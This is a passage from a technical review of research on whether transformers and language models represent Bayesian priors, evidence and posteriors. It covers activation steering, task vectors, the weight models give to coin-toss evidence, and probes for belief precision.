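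Mohammadpour and Franke then added multiples of the belief direction to the activations. If the networks use this direction to represent a belief about the parent, the change should also alter their prediction for a child they have not yet seen. For instance, raising the parent's probability of plus to 0.8 should bring an unseen child's probability to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The predictions for parent and child moved together approximately as Bayes' rule requires, most accurately when the link between them was strongest. This intervention provides causal evidence, which the regressions of Shai and colleagues did not.

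Measuring the strength of evidence from activations can therefore mislead. A probe along the belief direction would show no effect from a second agreeing child, even though the network's answer took it into account. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results do not transfer directly to large models. It is unknown whether anything similar explains the mismatch that Li and colleagues found between language models' belief weights and the number of coin tosses.

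### Two ways to infer a task

So far, the exact posterior has assumed that the observer considers only the hypotheses in the training data. Suppose a network was trained on only two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and now sees 60 heads in 100 tosses. If those are the only possible coins, the second is about a trillion times as likely as the first, and the right predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 0.8. An observer who allows for any coin would predict about 0.6. Both predictions follow Bayes' rule, but from different priors.

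Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that one transformer can do both. They trained networks on biased dice, linear regressions and Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends on the one before). When a network was trained on three tasks of one type, its middle-layer activations were close to a weighted average of three "task vectors", plus a part for the current token. The weights in this average tracked the exact posterior over the three tasks. Replacing them with arbitrary weights moved the output towards a mixture of the three tasks' predictions with those same weights. In the dice experiment, the output's divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

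Yan and colleagues then added many rare tasks, which together made up 10% of the training data. As the number of rare tasks grew, the networks got better at predicting sequences from tasks outside the training data. They also relied more on statistics of the current sequence, such as how often each face of a die had come up. The activations behind this second mode lay almost at right angles to the task vectors.

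To check that the two sets of activations have different functions, the researchers removed each in turn and measured how much the benefit of context fell. In the dice experiment, removing the task vectors' subspace reduced that benefit by 211% on the three common dice, so the network performed worse than it did without context, but by only 12% on new dice. Removing the other subspace reduced the benefit by 4% on the common dice and 96% on new ones. Removing a random subspace of the same size made little difference.

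A probe for the posterior over training tasks would therefore miss most of what such a network infers about a new task, and anyone measuring the prior's share would first have to establish which prior the network uses. The description in terms of task vectors also failed in a fourth task, which hid a string of nested brackets among random tokens. There, the network's state depended on the entire history of brackets.

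### Recovering the prior as well as the posterior

The probes recover a posterior at each position in these networks, but a posterior alone doesn't show how much came from the prior and how much from the latest token. In a hidden Markov model, though, the prior at each position is the previous posterior carried forward through the transition probabilities. A researcher who reads 0.80 after the first X and 0.92 after the second can carry 0.80 forward to get a prior of 0.74, then subtract the prior's log-odds from the new posterior's (2.4 − 1.0) to get the 1.4 contributed by the second X.

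This calculation relies on the researcher knowing that the machine's switching probability is 0.1. Someone who wrongly believed that the machine never switches would take 0.80 as the prior, crediting 1.4 to it and only 1.0 to the second X. Both splits fit the same two readings, so the readings alone cannot determine the prior's share.

The split between prior and evidence also may not match any step in the network. A one-layer transformer never uses the previous posterior, although its attention layer computes something similar. In the formula of Piotrowski and colleagues, the terms for earlier tokens can stand in for the prior, and the term for the current token can stand in for the evidence. After X, X, the earlier terms bring the belief to 0.74, which is the correct prior. Before the O, however, they bring it to 0.93, when the correct prior is 0.84. The feed-forward network then merges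 everything into one posterior.

Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text. Shai and colleagues note that exact posteriors become intractable as processes and contexts grow, and that the beliefs needed for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas, and the weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95. The weight moved in the right direction, but without an exact posterior they could not tell whether 0.95 was too high, and they call the evidence qualitative. Removing a subspace to see which answers get worse doesn't require a known process, but it cannot establish whether a belief has the right strength.

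In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a language model generated the training text while a hidden variable with eight states steered its activations. A linear probe could recover the exact posterior from a small transformer trained on this text, though with more noise than an ideal observer. The probe's R² was only about 0.08 lower on a control network that had seen the eight states equally often but had not learned the transitions between them. A network can recognise a state after enough tokens from it without knowing the transitions, so most of the probe's success did not depend on using them to form the next prior.

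Other researchers prompt a pretrained model with data from a known process. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* uses hidden Markov sequences. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2 infer the parameters of a normal distribution from samples. The experimenter knows how probable each sample is under each hypothesis, but pretraining has given the model its own expectations about which sequences or numbers are likely. An exact posterior calculated from the experimenter's prior can therefore differ from the model's, even if the model applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

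## Steering and examples as prior and evidence in a language model

A pretrained language model arrives with its expectations already in place. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that one can still control prior and evidence separately. On their account, a steering vector changes the prior, and examples in the prompt supply the evidence. The two should then add in log-odds:

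log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left side is the log-odds that the model answers in line with some concept c, such as a personality trait, rather than against it. The steering strength is m, and N is the number of examples, all of which fit the concept. The other four letters are constants that the researchers fit to the model's answers. (In this formula α is an exponent, not the steering strength.)

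### Where the terms come from

The constant b is the prior log-odds, which is what remains when there is no steering and the prompt has no examples.

For the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-probability of the examples under a concept falls by a fixed amount for each answer that contradicts it. All N answers fit c and contradict its opposite, so the evidence for c should grow in proportion to N. Language models learn more slowly than that from long prompts. Earlier work had found that a model's loss on the nth example, the negative log of the probability it gives to the right answer, falls towards a floor as A/n^α. Adding up A/n^α over N examples gives approximately

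A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α)

and this total becomes the evidence term, with γ = A/(1 − α). If α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence.

This step is closer to an educated guess than a derivation, because the finished formula contradicts the power law behind it. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the power law would halve the loss between 100 and 400 examples, but under the formula it falls from 0.018 to less than 0.000001. The evidence term is best treated as a curve that may fit over the range of prompts tested.

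The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that an activation vector h is a weighted sum of directions, one per concept, and that these directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose that a linear probe can read the log-odds of c from h as w · h plus a constant. If the directions don't overlap, w should point along c's own direction, d. Taking w = d for simplicity, adding m·d to the activations changes the log-odds by

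d · (m·d) = m‖d‖²

The shift doesn't depend on the original activations, so it is the same for every prompt, and a = ‖d‖². Bigelow and colleagues estimate a by fitting instead of calculating it from this formula, because a steering vector only approximates the true direction. The argument also requires the later layers to compute the answer from the same quantity that the probe measures.

### A worked case

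With the same illustrative constants, the evidence is the square root of N, and the model becomes more likely than not to answer in line with the concept when √N reaches 6, at 36 examples. Steering worth +2 lowers the requirement to √N = 4, or 16 examples. In general the switch comes at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, steering of +2 | Probability |
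|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | −1 | 0.27 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | +2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | +2 | 0.88 | +4 | 0.98 |

The same steering that has little effect without examples adds 46 percentage points after 25 examples. A slight increase in either the steering or the number of examples can therefore change behaviour abruptly, although the log-odds change smoothly. Steering of −2 would move the switch to 64 examples. Steering against a trait can only delay the switch, because the evidence in this formula grows without limit.

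### Predicting answers and switching points

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The main tasks were five sets of yes-or-no questions, each about a trait of personality or outlook that the models normally deny having. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the trait, followed by a new question. "Yes" fitted the trait for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a general bias towards "yes" could not be mistaken for the trait. The steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that fitted the trait and answers that did not. They added it at the single layer where it had the most effect.

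The researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They then fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages per model and trait. In Llama, predictions for held-out averages correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and predicted switching points correlated with observed ones at 0.97. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 in Qwen, and both were 0.97 in Gemma. The formula also fitted the much larger Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which needed only a few examples to switch.

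In another task, the model classified the sentiment of financial sentences after the researchers permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed far more examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that readily appear in models' self-descriptions, such as an interest in science.

The test behind these correlations was easier than it sounds. The researchers held out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, and 21 of the 29 strengths lie between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Most predictions therefore filled a small gap in a smooth curve that the formula had already fitted on both sides. Many of the averages are also close to 1, where the curve is flat and almost any S-shaped curve would fit. The switching points are better evidence because they fall where the curve is steep. A harder test would estimate the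 constant *a* from steered prompts without examples and the other constants from unsteered prompts, then predict the results for every combination of steering and examples.

### A changed prior, an extra observation or a push on the answer

Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change of prior because its effect doesn't depend on the prompt. But an extra piece of evidence can also add a constant to the log-odds. A hint that is 7.4 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other raises the log-odds by 2, however many examples came before it. The answers are the same whether we count the constant as prior or as evidence, so the fit can't show which reading is correct.

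If the formula is right, it rules out one version of the evidence reading, in which steering acts like k more examples of the same kind. The evidence would then be γ(N + k)^(1−α). In the worked case, steering worth +2 on an empty prompt would equal four examples. After 36 examples, four more would add only √40 − √36 = 0.32, but under the formula steering still adds 2.

The steering vector may instead push the model towards certain answers without changing any belief the model relies on. The formula cannot distinguish this from a change in belief, because it equates belief in the trait with the probability of an answer that fits the trait.

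In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) test whether editing a language model's internal representations changes what it computes from. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. If the edit changed what the model computes from, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. One model did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

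Shih and colleagues could not run this test on ordinary steering, where nobody knows the rule that later layers should apply, so they compared steering vectors with the models' natural activations on two word tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish. In Qwen, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled ones. In Llama, they were 26 times as long. When shortened to the natural length, they had almost no effect. Transplanting the natural activation at that one layer also had almost no effect, so the model may represent the task in several places.

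This result is a reason for caution about the belief reading, but it does not refute it. Shih and colleagues studied one task per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and they built their vectors differently from Bigelow and colleagues. But they showed that steering can work without recreating an activation that the model would reach from examples. A good fit to the model's answers would not reveal this.

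Bigelow and colleagues keep the steering on while the model reads the examples, so the model never has to retain the effect as a stored belief. In a coin-tossing task, Li and colleagues found that some beliefs installed by applying a steering vector once disappeared when the model saw new evidence. When they kept the vector on, it acted as a constant offset in Llama-3.1-8B, as the formula requires, but in Qwen3.8-27B the offset grew with the number of new tosses.

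### Why examples count for less and less

An ideal observer gains the same amount of evidence from every independent example, so the exponent 1 − α should be 1. One reason for a lower value may be that the examples are not independent. A hundred answers from one speaker, who might be playing a role, are weaker evidence of how the next speaker will answer than a hundred answers from different people.

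A language model may also allow for changes in its source. If it does, it should discount old examples, just as older letters counted for less in the two-state machine because the machine could have switched states. Sarfati and colleagues observed something like this in Llama-3.2-1B. They showed it 1,000 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 300, then changed the mean to 700. After 100 of the new numbers, an observer who assumed one unchanging distribution would estimate a mean of only about 336. The language model moved to the new mean much faster than that.

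A third explanation is that the slow growth comes from averaging. Suppose that on every question the log-odds start at −3 and grow in a straight line, by 1 per example on half the questions and by 0.1 on the rest:

| Examples | Fast questions | Slow questions | Average probability | Its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.12 | 0.56 | +0.2 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.27 | 0.63 | +0.6 |

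Although every question gains evidence at a steady rate, the first ten examples raise the log-odds of the average probability by 3.2 and the next ten by only 0.3. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over random prompts and questions, and they acknowledge that their formula suits averages better than individual answers. The fitted α may therefore partly reflect how much the questions differ. The switching point is where the average crosses one half, and a given question may switch much earlier or later.

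### More than two possibilities

The formula compares one concept with all the alternatives combined. Even in the three-label sentiment task, the researchers tracked only the probability of the permuted label. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same form for several competing hypotheses about a graph that a model must learn from its prompt. Each hypothesis has its own b, which is lower for more complex hypotheses. This makes the prior depend on something other than the learning curve, although the size of the complexity penalty is still fitted.

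When several hypotheses are mutually exclusive, changing the prior of one should not change the relative odds of the others. If a bird might be an eagle, a parrot or an owl, raising the prior probability of an eagle should not make a parrot more likely relative to an owl. An experiment with only two options cannot show whether steering preserves these relative odds.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate the story on six emotions, including happiness, sadness and anger. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. In a map of the emotions based on the model's ratings, the distance between two emotions helped predict how much steering one affected the other (a correlation of 0.65, and 0.42 for a similar map of genres). These side effects are consistent with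 a changed prior, because a story can be both sad and angry, and a reader who expects more sadness may reasonably expect more anger. But they mean that a single number a·m leaves out much of what the steering changed.

### Straight lines across curved surfaces

Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula holds only for moderate steering. Beyond a strength that differs between traits, the probability of an answer that matches the trait drifts towards 0.5 even after many examples, which no change of prior would cause. They fitted the formula only to strengths below this point, so its success there is weak evidence about steering in general.

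Curvature is a likely cause. Sarfati and colleagues found that Llama's activations follow a curve as the mean of the number distribution goes from 300 to 700. The midpoint of a straight line between the two ends lies off that curve, much as the midpoint of a straight line between two distant cities lies underground. When they steered along the straight line until the model's predictions centred on 500, the predictions were much too spread out. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to its original value. A researcher who steered along the straight line to change only the expected value would therefore also change the expected variability.

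*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven answers form a loop. Steering straight across the loop made probability jump between non-adjacent days, while steering around it moved probability through the days in order. Across four tasks, steering along the curve produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than straight steering did.

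Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes near the average activation for each day. Following it therefore gives the model activations typical of "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" along the way. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment by choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching, without using the curve, for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

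A short stretch of a gentle curve is nearly straight, which would explain why a linear steering term can work for weak steering on a yes-or-no question and fail for strong steering. It would not explain why steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini at any strength that Bigelow and colleagues report. The formula can fit this result by setting a to zero, so the result doesn't contradict the formula, but it doesn't support the claim that steering changes priors either. The researchers suggest that the model may represent the belief non-linearly, that their vectors may have missed it, or that the model may not represent the concept at all.

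A steering vector may also fail because later layers cancel its effect, even when the model still represents the belief. In the story experiments, probes at one layer predicted the emotion ratings well, but adding a probe's direction at that layer did not change the answers, because later layers cancelled the effect within a few steps. Steering seven layers at once did change them.

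## How much evidence a language model's belief about a coin is worth

The formula for steering and examples assumes that examples act on a language model as evidence. Coin tosses allow a stricter test of that assumption, because we can calculate what an ideal observer would predict after any series of tosses.

### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Suppose an observer with a uniform prior has seen three heads in four tosses and predicts heads with probability 4/6. The observer now invents a toss, drawing heads with that same probability, and treats it as real. An invented head raises the prediction to 5/7 and an invented tail lowers it to 4/7, but the average prediction is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6, the same as before. The observer can't learn about the coin from invented tosses. Statisticians call this unchanged average the martingale property, and it holds for every Bayesian observer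 who considers the order of the tosses irrelevant.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 for this property. The researchers showed each model 50 tosses and had it generate more. When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian observer, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, they left that range more often. When the data came from a normal distribution instead of a coin, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

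Long runs are a harsh test, however, because small errors accumulate. A model that goes wrong on 1% of tosses has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, therefore measured the size of the departures, as the number of extra bits needed to encode the next outcome with a model's probabilities instead of the ideal ones. After 256 outcomes, the difference was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the 1 bit that a fair toss carries. The models gave different predictions when the same outcomes came in a different order, which no ideal observer would do. Chlon and colleagues traced this to the way transformers encode position. Small transformers that they trained without position information were not sensitive to order.

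The low prediction error after 256 outcomes is weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because by then predicting the share of heads so far works equally well. Short sequences are more informative. After four outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions (averaged over orderings) were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the share of heads so far.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that the models mostly did act Bayesian, and attributed most of the errors to poor priors. Before seeing any tosses, every model they tested favoured heads. Telling a model how often the coin lands on heads had little effect unless the model had been trained to follow instructions. Showing it as few as three example tosses helped considerably.

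Gupta and colleagues' own fits suggest that the models' updates were further from ideal than this verdict implies. To match the models' predictions over a sequence of 100 tosses, they had to multiply the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new toss. The best values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Counts that shrink this way can never add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), so everything a model has seen carries the weight of about 11 tosses at 0.91 and fewer than two at 0.31. Some discounting of old tosses was reasonable, though, because the coin in these sequences switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through.

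In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models one toss per turn from a coin with a fixed probability of heads. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger models' often went too far towards 0 or 1. A model that makes an extreme prediction may be giving the tosses too much weight or exaggerating whatever it has inferred, and a single prediction is not enough to tell which.

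*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly follows it, because the system's departures from the model are informative. For coins, the most informative departures concern how much new evidence it takes to change a language model's prediction.

### Measuring a belief in tosses

Li and colleagues measured this firmness in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They set up beliefs about a coin in several ways:

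- A record lists the outcomes in order, as a string of H's and T's.
- A summary gives only the totals, such as 16 heads and 48 tails in 64 observations.
- A stated rate comes from a source that the prompt describes as accurate 95% or 55% of the time.
- An instruction tells the model to assume a particular probability of heads.
- Steering adds a vector to the model's activations.

They then added new tosses, usually sixteen, of which 25% or 75% were heads. They measured the model's prediction in two ways. The "continuation" is the probability the model gave to H as the next outcome, and the "estimate" is its answer to a question. One question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and another asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would make the same prediction whichever way it was measured.

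Belief weight compares how far the old and new tosses each move the prediction. The earlier example assumed a uniform prior, but the result also holds for a prior worth w₀ tosses, of which h₀ are heads. After n tosses with a proportion π of heads and m more with a proportion κ, an ideal observer predicts

p = (h₀ + nπ + mκ) / (w₀ + n + m)

The slopes on π and κ are a = n/(w₀ + n + m) and S = m/(w₀ + n + m), so

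w = m × a/S = n

The prior drops out. Exaggeration in the readout cancels too, so the weight avoids the ambiguity in the results of Samanta and colleagues.

After 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer with a uniform prior predicts the next toss with a slope of 0.78 on the fraction of heads in the old tosses and 0.20 on the fraction in the new ones. The three largest models had slopes of 0.50 to 0.65 on the old tosses and 0.32 to 0.38 on the new ones. A model with slopes of 0.56 and 0.35 gives the old evidence the weight of 16 × 0.56/0.35 ≈ 26 new tosses, instead of 64. The models' current predictions were reasonable, but they changed too much in response to new evidence.

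The same equation can also estimate the strength of the prior. With no old tosses, S = m/(w₀ + m), so w₀ = m(1 − S)/S. By this formula, the prior is equivalent to 887 tosses for Llama-3.1-8B's estimates, 14 for its continuations, and about 20 for Qwen3-8B's estimates. These figures are less reliable than the belief weights because the formula uses only one slope, so nothing cancels. A prior equivalent to 887 tosses corresponds to an S of about 0.018. An S that low could mean that the prior is very firm, or that the model responds to the question without using the listed tosses. The second explanation is more likely, because the same estimates followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of only 0.02.

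### Different readouts follow different evidence

Llama-3.1-8B's continuations followed the share of heads in a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.74, but barely changed with a stated rate (slope 0.01). Its estimates followed the stated rate with a slope of 0.99 and barely changed with the record (slope 0.02). Gupta and colleagues measured continuations, which helps explain why telling their models the coin's rate had so little effect. If they had asked for estimates, they might have concluded that stated rates have a large effect on models and examples have almost none.

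This split narrows in larger models. For instance, Qwen3.8-27B's estimates followed a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.97. For the smaller models, a claim about what the model believes about the coin makes sense only if it specifies how the model was asked.

### Records against summaries

A record of 64 tosses and a summary of its totals give an ideal observer the same information about the coin. Li and colleagues took pairs of prompts, one with a record and one with a summary, for which a model's estimates agreed to within 0.02, and added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose estimate moved about as far after one as after the other, and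 only when the question was about the next toss.

The belief weights for all nine models, where every entry should be 64, are:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
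| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Records are worth 20 to 53 tosses, and summaries are worth 9 to 151. The few values close to 64 may be partly luck. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B's summary of 64 tosses is worth 65. In a companion experiment with the same question, a summary of 8 tosses was worth 71 and one of 64 was worth 52. The model apparently used the proportion in the summary and made little use of the total.

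Larger models were no more accurate. On average, the weights were off by a factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. But the range of sizes is narrower when only active parameters are counted. The three largest are mixture-of-experts models, which use only 10 to 22 billion of their parameters for each token, so Qwen3-32B is the largest of the nine by that count.

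The layout of the prompt also changes how much the record counts. In Qwen3.8-27B's continuations, a 64-toss record was worth 21 tosses when the sixteen new tosses were on their own line and 111 when they continued the record's line. In Llama-3.1-8B, new tosses on the record's line had no effect. The prompt says that the coin has one fixed probability of heads, so the layout should make no difference.

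A model can get a high weight without consistently treating the old evidence as strong. After a summary and new tosses, 74% of Qwen3-235B's answers about the next 100 tosses just repeated the summary's proportion, while others pooled the counts or followed the new tosses. Suppose that half of a model's answers ignored the new tosses and half pooled everything correctly. The average slopes would be 0.89 for the old evidence and 0.098 for the new, which give a weight of 146 tosses, even though no single answer would give the old evidence that weight. Li and colleagues recognise this for the largest models, where they sampled individual answers. The smaller models' estimates are averages over a distribution of possible answers, so they could hide a similar mixture.

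### Writing out the counts

The errors nearly vanished when models reasoned in writing before they answered. Li and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B. With written reasoning, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. In at least 94% of cases, the models added the old and new counts in their reasoning and calculated one proportion from the total.

When a model miscounted the tosses, it usually based its answer on the wrong count instead of the record. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 179 of the 183 cases where the written and true counts implied different answers. Reasoning had less effect when the models were given a stated rate, which has no count to add. Depending on the case, they answered from the new tosses alone, combined the rate with the tosses, or calculated the probability that the source was right.

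Without lengthy reasoning, three proprietary models did better than the open ones. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, treated a record of 64 tosses as worth 67 to 72 tosses and a summary as worth 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight of 58 to 64, though it still reasoned on 5% of the prompts. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both a weight of 66. The errors are therefore not inevitable in current systems, but outsiders cannot tell what computation these models use to avoid them.

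### How quickly steered beliefs fade

Steering can make a model predict what it would after reading a particular record of tosses, even when no tosses support that prediction. Li and colleagues took the average difference between activations on records with 75% and 25% heads. They added it once, at the last few positions of a sixteen-toss record, and then let the model read on normally. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the prediction by about as much as swapping the records.

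After sixteen new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept 42% of the difference between real records but at most 12% of the steered difference. Qwen3-8B kept 43% and at most 24%, respectively. An ideal observer would keep 53%. The steered difference did not shrink in either model when an equally long description of a town library replaced the new tosses, so adding text was not enough to cause the loss.

In Qwen3.8-27B, between 34% and 61% of the difference produced by steering remained after sixteen tosses, compared with 29% of the difference produced by a real record. Three quarters of this model's layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent memory, which they update at each token and carry forward. A change to the activations could enter that memory and persist there. However, Qwen3.8-27B is also newer and larger than the two models where the effect of steering faded, and it was the only recurrent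 model the researchers steered. The other three models they could steer gave no continuations suitable for the test, so it is still a guess that the recurrent layers made the difference last.

These results matter to anyone who uses steering to change a model's behaviour, because the output may look exactly as intended right after steering and still revert after a few lines of contrary evidence. They also matter to developers who replace a long conversation with a summary to save space. The summary may preserve the model's current answer but change how far later evidence moves it.

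### Stored counts or repeated reading

Li and colleagues propose that a model estimates the proportion from the text each time it answers, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind its prediction, so the firmness of its belief depends on that new estimate. This would explain why the question and the layout matter so much, since they affect what the model attends to. It would also explain why a steered prediction fades, since there are no tosses in the text to support it.

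In their most direct test, they let Llama-3.1-8B process a record of 64 tosses normally, then blocked attention to the first 48 from every position after the record. The last sixteen tosses stayed visible, and the model had computed their activations with the first 48 in view. If the model had carried a running count to the end of the record, hiding the earlier tosses should have made little difference. But the belief weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, below the 6.6 for an ordinary sixteen-toss record. The record's influence on the current prediction fell by about as much.

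In another test, they copied activations from the last positions of a 64-toss record to the same positions in an 8-toss record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was still worth about 2 tosses after the copying, compared with 21 for the long one. This is reasonable evidence that the last few positions do not store the weight, but a model could spread a count over many positions. Qwen3.8-27B could also store the count in its recurrent memory, which the copying left mostly unchanged.

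Chlon and colleagues obtained results that seem to contradict the proposal. Their linear probes recovered the numbers of heads and tosses from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9998. Part of this is easy, because both numbers grow with the length of the sequence, which can be inferred from position. But patching a few directions in Qwen2.5-7B's activations between prompts with different counts also restored 85% to 88% of the difference in the log-odds of the next outcome, while patching random directions restored none.

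So at least one model computes something like a count and uses it to predict the next outcome. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' measurements, because Chlon and colleagues never added new outcomes after patching to test whether the belief had become firmer. Still, saying that these models compute no count seems too strong. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that any count they compute does not reliably determine how far new evidence moves their direct answers.

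The proposal also has limited predictive power. Li and colleagues made seven predictions based on the smaller models before running the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. As predicted, the question and the form of the evidence changed the weight in five of six cases, though in one of these the difference went the opposite way from the smaller models. The more specific predictions, such as that a summary's weight would grow more slowly than its total, held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate.

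All of this evidence comes from one task, in which a coin has a fixed probability and every toss counts equally. Most beliefs have no natural unit of evidence like a toss. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far successive pieces of evidence moved models' beliefs about scientific claims, on a log-odds scale that starts at zero for every model. The model whose beliefs moved furthest, Qwen3 without reasoning, also had the worst Brier score, a standard measure of error in probabilities. A large movement can come from strong evidence, a weakly held belief or overreaction, and these are hard to distinguish without a unit of evidence to count.

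### Reading precision from activations

In the coin task, belief weight is closely related to precision. If an ideal observer starts with a uniform prior and predicts heads with probability p after n tosses, its belief about the coin has precision (n + 3)/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, the precision is 44 after 8 tosses and 268 after 64. A researcher might try to fit a linear probe that estimates this number from a model's activations.

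A probe could recover the number of tosses perfectly and still be wrong about how much evidence the model's belief is worth. A summary of 64 tosses contains the number 64, so a probe could easily find it, but the belief may be worth 13 tosses or 151. The belief's weight can also depend on a question that comes after the summary. In Qwen3-32B, the same summary was worth 128 tosses when the question was about the next 100 tosses and 42 when it was about the next toss. Activations at the end of the summary are identical in both cases because they cannot depend on later text, so no single number read from them could match both weights.

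Two other quantities, the spread of the data and the model's confidence, are easy to mistake for precision. Sarfati and colleagues found that Llama-3.2's activations follow a curve as the spread of a normal distribution changes, but that spread is different from uncertainty about the mean. After 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the spread is still 100, while the uncertainty about the mean should have fallen to about 3. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), linear probes on Gemma 3 27B accounted for 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of it. But equal confidence can rest on very different amounts of evidence, as with the two coin observers who both predicted 0.5.

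A convincing probe for precision would therefore have to predict how far new tosses move the model's belief, on summaries as well as on the records used to fit the probe. Changing the activations along the probe's direction should also make the belief harder to move without altering the current prediction. Li and colleagues tried a simple version of this in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the average difference between activations on 64-toss and 8-toss records and added it to the activations on the 8-toss records. The 8-toss records were still worth only 3 to 5 tosses of evidence, compared with 17 for the 64-toss records.

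## Decoding prior, update and posterior from a fine-tuned recommender

Nobody had trained the models in the coin experiments to weigh evidence correctly, so if a probe fails to find precision in their activations, it may be because the models don't represent it. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined a more promising case, language models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to imitate an exact Bayesian reasoner. They tried to read the prior, the update and the posterior from the residual stream.

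They set four requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker. Its choices should match those of the exact Bayesian reasoner, and its activations should encode the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes. Changing those beliefs should change its choices, and the step from belief to choice should follow the Bayesian calculation.

### The flight task

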